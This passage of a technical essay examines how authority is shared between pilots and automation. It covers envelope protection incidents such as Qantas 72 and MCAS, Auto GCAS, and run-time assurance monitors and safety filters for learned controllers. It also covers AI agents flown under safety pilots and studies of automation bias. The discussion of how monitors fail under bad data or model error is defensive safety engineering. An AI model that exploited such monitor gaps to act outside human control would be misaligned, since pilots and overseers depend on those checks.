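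Boeing has traditionally used limits that a pilot can exceed with force. On the 777, for example, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, and the column becomes heavier as the aircraft nears a stall. These limits would count as soft in Inagaki and Sheridan's distinction between hard and soft protection for drivers.

Hard limits are most useful when a pilot needs maximum performance immediately. A crew escaping from rising terrain can pull fully back without finding the edge of the stall by feel. In 2009, a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. American investigators concluded that the aircraft's stall protection had allowed the captain to pull fully back just above the water without risk of stalling. They also found that the same control logic reduced the aircraft's response to his nose-up input shortly before touchdown.

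Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a pilot may reasonably choose to damage the aircraft to save it. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed with a badly damaged tail, and everyone survived. But it is unclear whether the crew needed the full 5 g to recover, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive. The accident is better evidence for building in structural reserves than for letting pilots use them.

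### Qantas 72

Hard limits also depend on the computers having correct information. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded even though the aircraft was flying normally. About two minutes later, the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. A second, smaller drop followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many when they hit the ceiling.

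The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to a false angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The figure matched the aircraft's altitude data, which the faulty unit had apparently labelled as angle of attack. The flight computers had three sources for this measurement and logic for rejecting a bad one. When one value suddenly departed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false spike was present at the end of that period, they could accept it as genuine.

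The flight control computers then treated a nearly level aircraft as though it was about to stall. High-angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a separate function that counters unwanted pitch-up added 6, for a total close to the largest such command the design could produce at that point. The captain was right about the aircraft's condition but could not immediately cancel the command by pulling harder.

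The aircraft had three sensors, but the accident still happened because the way the computers chose between them was flawed. Voting can also fail if two sensors have the same wrong reading. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle as it climbed away from Bilbao. The angle-of-attack protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. They had to hold the stick back until they switched off an air data unit, which disabled the protection.

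Bad data can also make the automation on Boeing aircraft act against the pilot. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up after its data unit used a failed accelerometer, and its speed fell until the stall warning activated. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose by hand, and nobody was hurt. The incident shows the value of giving pilots a direct way to take over from automation acting on false data. It isn't a fair test of soft against hard limits, because the failures and automatic functions involved were different.

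Australian investigators identified only one case, Qantas 72, in which this flaw had caused a pitch-down command in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though a single event gives only a rough estimate. The rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure but above the limit for a catastrophic one. A failure this rare might never appear in a flight-test programme, so designers needed to find it by analysing how the computers handled the data.

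### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that takes complete control for a few seconds. Disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of them. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to project the aircraft's path. If it predicts an impact, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

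The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions" (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but the designers ranked it last, accepting that the system might fail to prevent some collisions in order to avoid causing harm or getting in the pilot's way. A recovery that could injure the pilot or damage the aircraft would violate the first requirement, and one that interrupted a deliberate low pass would violate the second.

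To satisfy the second requirement, Auto GCAS activates only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up. At constant speed, the height lost in a pull-up is

height lost = (*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *γ* is the dive angle and *n* is the load in g. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 390 knots loses about 440 feet during a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at about 330 feet per second, so one second spent rolling the wings level uses up another 330. Ignoring safety margins, the system could wait until the aircraft was 770 feet above the terrain. A pilot who needed two more seconds to notice the danger and respond would have to start at about 1,430 feet. If the aircraft is still diving at 770 feet, the pilot has probably missed the danger.

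Waiting this long prevents many nuisance activations but leaves almost no room for error in the terrain data or the predicted path. Hobbs and Li describe hardware and software checks on each request to manoeuvre, and risk settings that can vary with the mission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flight testers at Edwards Air Force Base made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, which included flights among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

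Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it. The system can therefore recover the aircraft when an unconscious pilot cannot approve the recovery, and a conscious pilot who sees that the terrain data are wrong can cancel it. In May 2016, it recovered an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) lists this as the fourth confirmed save.

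Psychologists have studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS because pilots can turn it off. Hobbs and Li, summarising this research, say that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. In one study, a pilot predicted that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Nobody measured whether pilots did so, but the prediction supports the decision to rank avoiding interference above preventing collisions. Operators also tend to think better of a system when it behaves as its designers said it would. Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, a manoeuvre simple enough for pilots to learn in advance and recognise when it happens.

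Hobbs and Li give the latest count in these sources, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since the system entered the fleet in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the same total. AFRL's undated page gives a lower, probably older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These numbers are strong evidence that the system prevents some deaths, but they don't show how many nuisance activations occurred for each save.

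An airliner could not use the same timing. At the 2.5 g limit typical of airliners, the pull-up in the example would lose about 1,150 feet instead of 440, so an automatic system would have to act earlier, when a competent crew might still be about to recover. This would make it harder to prevent collisions without interfering with the crew. The F-16 system succeeds partly because the aircraft is agile enough for the system to wait.

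### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had a narrower purpose than the other systems, but its failures had much worse consequences. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, the engines produce extra lift that pushes the nose up and makes the control column feel lighter than certification rules allow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

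Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-load were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight, where the stabiliser has to move further to produce the same effect. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-load condition. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS, because it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

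The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. MCAS could move the stabiliser that far in about nine seconds. If the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, every cycle would leave the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down, and after six cycles the aircraft would be 3 degrees out of trim. To keep the aircraft in trim, the pilot had to reverse each activation completely while flying the aircraft and dealing with other alarms.

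Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s this interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that cutout for MCAS because the system was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling. Two switches on the centre console could cut electrical power to the trim motor. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the symptoms as a runaway stabiliser and use those switches, but it had not described MCAS in the flight crew manual.

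On 28 October 2018, technicians fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with an additional pilot riding in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches and continued to Jakarta with the stall warning still active. The flight shows that pilots could recover, but other crews might not recognise the problem in time.

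The next morning, a different crew took off as Lion Air 610. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo the system's movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

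Before the second accident, Boeing had told airlines about the repeated nose-down trim and how to stop it. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. After two MCAS activations, the crew used the cutout switches. This stopped the automatic movement but also turned off the electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to correct the stabiliser, which was still too far nose-down. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the aerodynamic load made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 people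 in total.

American and French investigators argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's failure to reduce thrust. This failure probably made recovery harder, but the crew had to diagnose false stall and speed warnings at low altitude while a system they had not commanded moved the stabiliser. To override it, they had to diagnose the problem correctly, follow a procedure and then exert more strength than they had.

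Boeing's revised system compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It moves the stabiliser only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and it can never command more movement than a pilot can counter with the column alone. This last limit is especially relevant to learned controllers because it reduces the harm from a false activation even when the pilot doesn't know what caused it.

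### Comparing the systems

Designers should judge whether a system has enough redundancy by what it can do when its data are wrong, because the number of sensors alone does not show how safe it is. Each aircraft carries only one TCAS unit, and airlines may operate for a limited time without it because the crew still has air traffic control and its own lookout. MCAS needed better protection against a false reading because it could drive the aircraft towards the ground. Designers should also test how a system chooses between sensors that disagree.

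The records in the table cannot be compared directly as accident rates because the systems have different purposes and very different numbers of flight hours.

| System | Trigger | Extent of authority | Pilot's means of override | Sensor redundancy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Predicted close approach to another aircraft | Instructs the pilot; on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot flies the advisory | May decline if compliance is dangerous, but must never do the opposite | One unit, dependent on the other aircraft's transponder | On at least 25,000 aircraft; 71 died at Überlingen after one crew flew against an advisory |
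| ACAS Xa | Predicted close approach, judged from an optimised table | Instructs the pilot | Same as TCAS II | Can combine transponder replies with position broadcasts | European approval in March 2025; evidence mainly from simulation |
| Airbus envelope protection | Approach to a flight limit | Blocks commands beyond the limit and can lower the nose | Extra force doesn't remove the limit; switching off data units can disable it | Three angle-of-attack sensors | Helped in the Hudson landing; at least 119 injured on Qantas 72 |
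| Boeing 777 envelope protection | Approach to a flight limit | Makes the controls heavier | Push or pull harder, or disconnect the flight computers | Fault-tolerant data unit with a separate backup | Crew recovered from a data fault in 2005, though this did not test the limits themselves |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted impact with terrain, at the last moment | Full control during a short recovery | Override function | Checks on each request to manoeuvre | 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved |
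| MCAS, original design | High angle of attack from one sensor | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation, repeatedly | Trim switches interrupt it; cutout switches stop it | One of two sensors at a time, with no comparison | 346 deaths in two accidents |

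## Monitors and shared control for learned controllers

Boeing limited the revised MCAS to movements that a pilot can counter, whatever caused the activation. Run-time assurance similarly limits controllers that nobody can fully verify, including learned ones. Engineers add simpler functions that check the learned controller's commands in flight and can block or replace them. The safety case then depends mainly on these simpler functions.

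### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the basic design, called Simplex, in 2001. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft. Before a command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state it would put the aircraft in. If the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

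The monitor checks only whether the aircraft would remain recoverable, because it may be impossible to establish whether a control command is a good one, as Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A learned system could therefore fly a needlessly long route around a storm without triggering the backup.

Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight control software written specially for it. A secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

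He also counts people among the components that nobody can verify. After major surgery, a patient may control a morphine pump, which has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. A cockpit monitor could treat the pilot the same way.

The standards body ASTM turned this kind of design into an industry standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only drones. The committee still wrote the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for drones, but accepts that it may suit some crewed aircraft. The standard's term for the untrusted part is the "complex function", which can be any hardware or software not developed by accepted aerospace methods.

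Under the standard, the more severe the consequences if the complex function fails, the more rigorously engineers must develop everything around it. If a learned controller could crash the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup would typically need assurance level A, but the learned model would not. The developer could also retrain the model without verifying the other parts again, which makes it easier to decide how much old evidence still applies. ASTM nevertheless tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. A controller that triggered the backup on every flight would be useless even if the backup always worked.

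### Acting while recovery is still possible

A monitor that switches to the backup only when the aircraft breaks a limit acts too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't stop it in time. The monitor's boundary must therefore enclose only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

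Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude, or floor. If the backup stops a descent by levelling off,

height needed = *v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the descent rate, *τ* is the delay before the aircraft responds, and *a* is the upward acceleration the backup can produce. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², an aircraft descending at 12 m/s needs 54 metres. At 24 m/s it needs 180 metres, more than three times as much. An aircraft that is 50 metres above the floor and descending at 12 m/s has broken no limit, but the backup can no longer keep it from doing so.

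ASTM requires designers to count every part of the delay, including the time to detect the problem, choose a backup, start it and switch to it. The standard uses two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means the run-time assurance has failed. The gap has to be wide enough for the recovery, but widening it increases nuisance activations.

The backup must also end in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. An aeroplane can't stop and stay where it is as a car can, so its backup might end in a holding pattern at a safe altitude, which it can maintain only while the fuel lasts.

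Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this may be intractable for complex aircraft. Alternatively, an onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre and switch to it when the next command would leave no safe path. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. However, with this method even a learned model can generate the recovery path, because the monitor checks each path before relying on it. If a new path fails the check, the aircraft can still follow the last one that passed.

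None of this helps where either the monitor or the backup doesn't work. ASTM defines the coverage of the whole system as

coverage = (conditions where a monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (conditions where a backup can recover).

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. A monitor that detects when an aircraft descends too low, whatever its speed, does not protect the aircraft when it is flying too slowly for the backup to pull up.

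A go-around is the natural backup on the approach to the wet runway. It remains possible well below 500 feet, so a Simplex monitor could let the captain continue without settling who is right. However, once the crew selects reverse thrust after touchdown, they must normally stop. A monitor that waited for the last possible moment would command the climb at or just above the runway, where an unnecessary climb does the most harm.

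Designers also have to specify when control returns to the learned system. If control returns as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, the same bad command may push the aircraft out again, and control may switch back and forth several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person reviewing the problem and handing control back. Such a latch would have stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly.

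### When the monitor is wrong

The monitor needs reliable data, so under F3269 a separate function checks incoming data before the monitor or backup can use them. It first rejects values outside the possible range, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It then tests whether the remaining values are consistent with each other and with known models of how the aircraft behaves.

The second test matters more for the kind of fault that caused MCAS to activate wrongly. The false reading on the Lion Air aircraft might have passed a range check, but comparing it with the other sensor, or with the aircraft's speed and pitch, would have shown that it was wrong.

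The monitor needs a rule for what to do when it finds bad data. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, so the pilot loses protection but avoids a false manoeuvre. That is reasonable when a competent pilot is flying, but less so when the monitor is the only protection against an untested learned controller. In that case, disconnecting the controller may be safer.

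An error in the model of the aircraft can be just as serious. Suppose ice on the wings halves the available acceleration in the example above, from 2 to 1 m/s². Stopping a 12 m/s descent now takes 90 metres. A monitor that still switches at 54 metres would work as designed, but the aircraft would descend through the floor. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the mathematical guarantees apply to the model and may not hold if the real aircraft differs much from it. Designers can require the backup to work for the worst case within a stated range of errors, but the monitor will then intervene earlier on the many flights without ice.

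Learned perception adds another source of error. *GUARDIAN* (2026) examines a taxiing aircraft whose controller depends on a perception model, while an attacker alters the model's observations. The method calculates a range of possible positions and headings for the aircraft, then filters the steering command so that it is safe across that range. In simulation, this kept the aircraft on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds per step, fast enough for taxiing. The method still needs a valid limit on the perception error.

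A pilot and the system sometimes disagree about the quantity that the monitor needs. For landing, a natural safety margin is the runway remaining minus the distance needed to stop. On a runway with 1,900 metres available, that margin might be 400 metres if braking is good, or minus 200 metres if there is standing water. A monitor supplied with the half-hour-old report of standing water would block the landing, however well engineers had verified its software. Run-time assurance is therefore stronger for limits on quantities that sensors measure directly, such as altitude or bank angle, than for the judgement that the captain and the adviser disagree about.

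### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup replaces the whole command, even if only a small part of it was dangerous. A safety filter instead finds the safe command closest to the requested one. In a common form, it solves this problem many times a second:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*_requested)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

Here *u* is the command that reaches the aircraft, *h* is the safety margin and d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant *γ* sets how quickly the aircraft may use up the margin. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks and reaches zero when no margin is left.

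For an altitude floor, *h* is the height above the floor and *u* can be the descent rate. Then d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ *γh*. With *γ* = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to a tenth of its height above the floor per second. The table applies this limit to a requested descent rate of 12 m/s, and its last column assumes an altimeter that reads 30 metres too high.

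| True height above the floor | Permitted descent rate | Command after filtering | Command with the faulty altimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 20 m/s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 120 m | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 50 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 10 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 3 m/s |

At 200 metres, the filter changes nothing. Below 120 metres, it begins to slow the descent, and by 50 metres it has cut the rate to 5 m/s. The aircraft keeps slowing as it approaches the floor, reaching 50 metres about nine seconds after the filter first acts and 6 metres after thirty seconds. With the faulty altimeter, the aircraft descends through the floor and settles towards a level 30 metres below it. Subtracting the largest plausible altimeter error from *h* would prevent this, but the filter would then intervene higher up.

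A larger *γ* delays the intervention but makes it harsher. At 0.1 per second, slowing from 12 m/s initially takes an upward acceleration of 1.2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 0.5 per second, the filter would not intervene until 24 metres and would then need 6 m/s², three times what the backup in the earlier example could produce. The formula treats the descent rate as something the aircraft can change instantly, so a practical filter's margin has to include the height needed to slow down.

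Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simple simulated vehicle approaching an obstacle. The filter intervened more gradually but slightly earlier. The researchers still recommend a backup controller for cases in which the filter finds no safe command. That can happen when limits conflict, for example if the aircraft must climb to avoid terrain but descend to avoid another aircraft. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may break a less important limit. Another option is to combine the monitors so that the computer considers only manoeuvres that avoid both dangers, but this costs more and takes longer to develop.

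### Whether the filter should limit the pilot

The same equation can limit the learned system alone or both it and the pilot, depending on where engineers put the filter. If they put it on the learned system's output, the pilot's commands bypass it and the pilot keeps full authority. At 50 metres, the system could descend at no more than 5 m/s, but the pilot could take over and descend at 12 m/s. A faulty altimeter can't cause the filter to block the pilot's escape manoeuvre, but the filter also can't limit a disoriented pilot's commands.

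If engineers put the filter after the point where the pilot's and the learned system's commands are combined, it limits the pilot too. The pilot can then choose any descent rate up to 5 m/s without approval, but not 12 m/s. Authority passes gradually to the filter as the aircraft nears the floor, and none passes to the learned system. The filter is conventional automation, so the developer can verify it more easily. But it resembles Airbus's hard limits, and a false measurement could leave the pilot in the same position as the captain of Qantas 72.

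Limiting the pilot also requires designers to foresee every good reason for crossing the limit. An altitude floor has to switch off for a normal landing, and the crew that landed on the Hudson would have needed it to switch off over a river, where no database lists a runway. A switch that turns the filter off, or a limit the pilot can override with extra force, covers such cases if the pilot has time and knows what is resisting the command.

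These arguments favour always limiting the learned system but limiting the pilot only in selected cases. A learned controller has no legal claim to authority and may fail in ways its designers cannot anticipate, so restricting it to commands from which the aircraft can recover has little downside. Limiting the pilot makes most sense where sensors can measure the danger reliably and pilots almost never have a reason to cross the limit.

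### Blended commands and force feedback

Instead of choosing one party's command, a blended controller combines them:

*u* = *α* × *u*_pilot + (1 − *α*) × *u*_system.

The weight *α* runs from 0, where the system has sole control, to 1, where the pilot does. In between, neither can determine the aircraft's movement alone, so blending reduces the authority of both by EASA's definition. Blending works well when the commands are similar. If the pilot commands a 10-degree bank and the system commands 14 degrees, an equal blend gives 12 degrees and halves the effect of a small error by either.

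Blending the pilot's and the system's commands can fail badly even when either command alone would be safe. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the pilot commands a 20-degree bank to the left while the system commands 20 degrees to the right. Either turn would clear the obstacle, but with equal weights the commands average to zero bank and the aircraft flies straight into it.

Giving the pilot more weight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With *α* = 0.7, the result is 8 degrees of left bank. In ten seconds at 70 metres per second, a 20-degree bank moves an aircraft about 175 metres sideways, but an 8-degree bank moves it only about 70 metres. If the obstacle extends 100 metres to each side, the aircraft hits it while turning in the direction the pilot chose.

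Averaging the pilot's and system's commands is safe when every command between two safe commands is also safe. This is true of descent rates near a floor: if 2 and 4 m/s are both safe, so is any rate between them. It isn't true of turns around an obstacle, because a command between a safe left turn and a safe right turn can steer the aircraft into the obstacle. The pilot and system therefore have to agree on a side before the computer blends their commands, much as two TCAS units select opposite directions before their crews manoeuvre.

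A pilot who compensates for the system's input in a blend can also end up banking more than intended when that input changes. In the example, the pilot has to command 37 degrees of left bank to get 20, because the system is commanding a right bank. If the system then switches to a 20-degree left bank as well, the aircraft banks 32 degrees until the pilot reacts.

Force feedback lets the pilot feel the disagreement. Motors push the stick towards the position that matches the system's command, with a force that grows with the difference between the two commands. If the force is 5 newtons per degree, a pilot holding the stick 4 degrees away feels 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag. The stick's position alone determines the command, so a pilot who pushes hard enough can still give exactly the command they want.

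The force could alert the pilot to a conflict they would otherwise miss. However, the pilot couldn't tell the reason for the conflict from the force alone, and could still mistake the force for turbulence unless a display identified its source. Designers also have to limit the force to what any pilot can resist for as long as the disagreement might last.

### Air-Guardian

In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead based the transfer of control on where the pilot and the system were paying attention. They trained a neural network called Air-Guardian to imitate expert flying. An algorithm identifies the parts of the image that most influence the network's commands, and an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. If the distance between the centres of these two attention patterns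 exceeds a threshold, Air-Guardian takes control. Otherwise, the pilot flies.

In the simulator test, six people steered a fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon towards a series of waypoints. Each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46 to 23 percent and the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49. The researchers report that the fall in collisions was statistically significant.

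Yin and colleagues chose participants with no training in the task because the guardian, which had learned from only two hours of expert flying, was no better than a professional pilot. The result shows that the guardian can help novices, but a trained pilot would make fewer errors for it to prevent and might lose control to a less capable system. The experiment also had no rounds in which the guardian flew alone or took over at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from comparing attention and how much from giving a better pilot more time at the controls.

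The researchers then had six people fly a quadrotor drone towards a red camping chair. Each person made 16 flights, half of them with the guardian, from four starting points. With the guardian, the average maximum speed was 29 percent lower, and the greatest distance from the direct path was about 17 percent smaller. For this comparison, the researchers estimated the pilot's attention with a network trained to imitate one person, instead of using each participant's own gaze. The 96 flights also came from six people, so they provide less evidence than 96 flights by different people would.

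Attention may reveal a problem before the aircraft is in danger, which a monitor of altitude or speed can't do. But it is an imperfect sign of disagreement. A captain looking away from the runway may be watching a storm cell that Air-Guardian can't detect, and the system could take control because the captain looked away. The captain and the system may also focus on the same runway but disagree about whether to land. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't guarantee safety if it doesn't check the pilot's commands when the two attention patterns agree, and they suggest adding safety constraints.

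Pilots also have to know when control has shifted. MIT News reported that feedback on Air-Guardian suggested an indicator, such as a bar, might show more intuitively when the guardian takes over. If the pilot misses the change, attention-based switching would create the same kind of conflict as an autopilot that changes mode without the pilot noticing.

### Learned controllers on fighter aircraft

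Military tests have gone further than civil ones in giving learned systems the controls of full-sized aircraft. These tests usually rely on a safety pilot as well as software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes one such arrangement. A neural network proposes commands, and a filter passes them unchanged if they keep the aircraft inside a permitted area and clear of collisions. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest safe command. The safety pilot's commands bypass the filter and go directly to a selector, which switches to the pilot if the pilot asks for control or if a second monitor finds that the aircraft has broken a safety limit.

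In December 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force began flying learned agents on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Over the following months, they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, an agent flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

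The Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The pilot kept authority over the simulated weapons and could take back control of the aircraft from the agent.

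These flights show that a learned system can manoeuvre a real fighter under close supervision. They provide much less evidence about disagreements between pilots and AI, because the programmes tested the agents' flying and the safety pilots were there to stop the agents if necessary. Nobody measured how often a pilot would overrule a sound manoeuvre or accept a bad one.

The safety pilots in the fighter tests were the backup for untrusted software, which reverses the usual roles in run-time assurance. In ASTM's example of ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the untrusted function and the software is the backup. F3269 allows a person to fill either role, but it requires a backup to be available whenever the monitor selects it. It also notes that a licence doesn't account for every way a person can fail.

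A test pilot who has briefed for the flight and is watching the agent can come close to meeting that requirement. An airline pilot several hours into a flight, with other tasks to do, probably can't respond as quickly. If the pilot needs eight seconds to take over instead of the software's 1.5, stopping a 12 m/s descent takes 132 metres instead of 54. The monitor would have to hand over control much earlier, and it would do so on more flights that needed no intervention.

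## How pilots behave when the system disagrees

The calculations of who should prevail assumed that the pilot and the system each reach a view before comparing them. In a cockpit, the pilot often hears the system's advice first, and the advice can change what the pilot checks and decides. The safety of the pair then depends on two rates. The acceptance rate, *A*, is how often the pilot goes along with the system when it is right. The correction rate, *C*, is how often the pilot rejects or repairs its output when it is wrong. If the system is right with probability *m*,

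P(the pair is right) = *m* × *A* + (1 − *m*) × *C*.

A single figure for "trust" or "compliance" can't show whether pilots use a system well. A pilot who obeys every instruction accepts all of the system's good advice but corrects none of its mistakes, while a pilot who distrusts the system will correct more mistakes but also reject more good advice. Many studies measure only how often pilots accept good advice or only how often they correct mistakes.

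### Automation bias

People with an automated aid tend to let it replace their own checking, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a wrong instruction from the aid (a commission error) or miss an event because the aid did not alert them to it (an omission error).

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong.

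| What the aid did | Number of events | Result with the aid | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 94% answered correctly | 82% answered correctly |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% resisted | No instruction to resist |

The students accepted nearly all the good advice but corrected only about a third of the bad. The aid still raised their overall score, from about 84 to 89 out of 100, because its advice was usually right.

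These figures also imply a limit on how often such an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. If all errors are equally harmful, and people behave the same way however often the aid fails, the limit is about 20 percent of events. If the errors caused by the aid's failures are twice as harmful as the others, the limit drops to about 11 percent. This aid failed in 12 percent of events, so it would then have done slightly more harm than good.

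On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so overconfidence in its accuracy doesn't fully explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Pilots in simulators have made mistakes similar to those of students pressing buttons, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 25 percent of pilots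 with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

The false fire warning measures only whether pilots correct the system when it is wrong. Pilots who shut down an engine quickly after a false warning would probably do the same after a real one, when delay could be dangerous. The pilots' actions also differed from their answers, which is a reason to treat surveys of pilots' attitudes to AI with caution.

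### Responses to false alerts

Frequent false alerts can make people ignore good advice. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half the alarms were true, they responded to about half of all the alarms.

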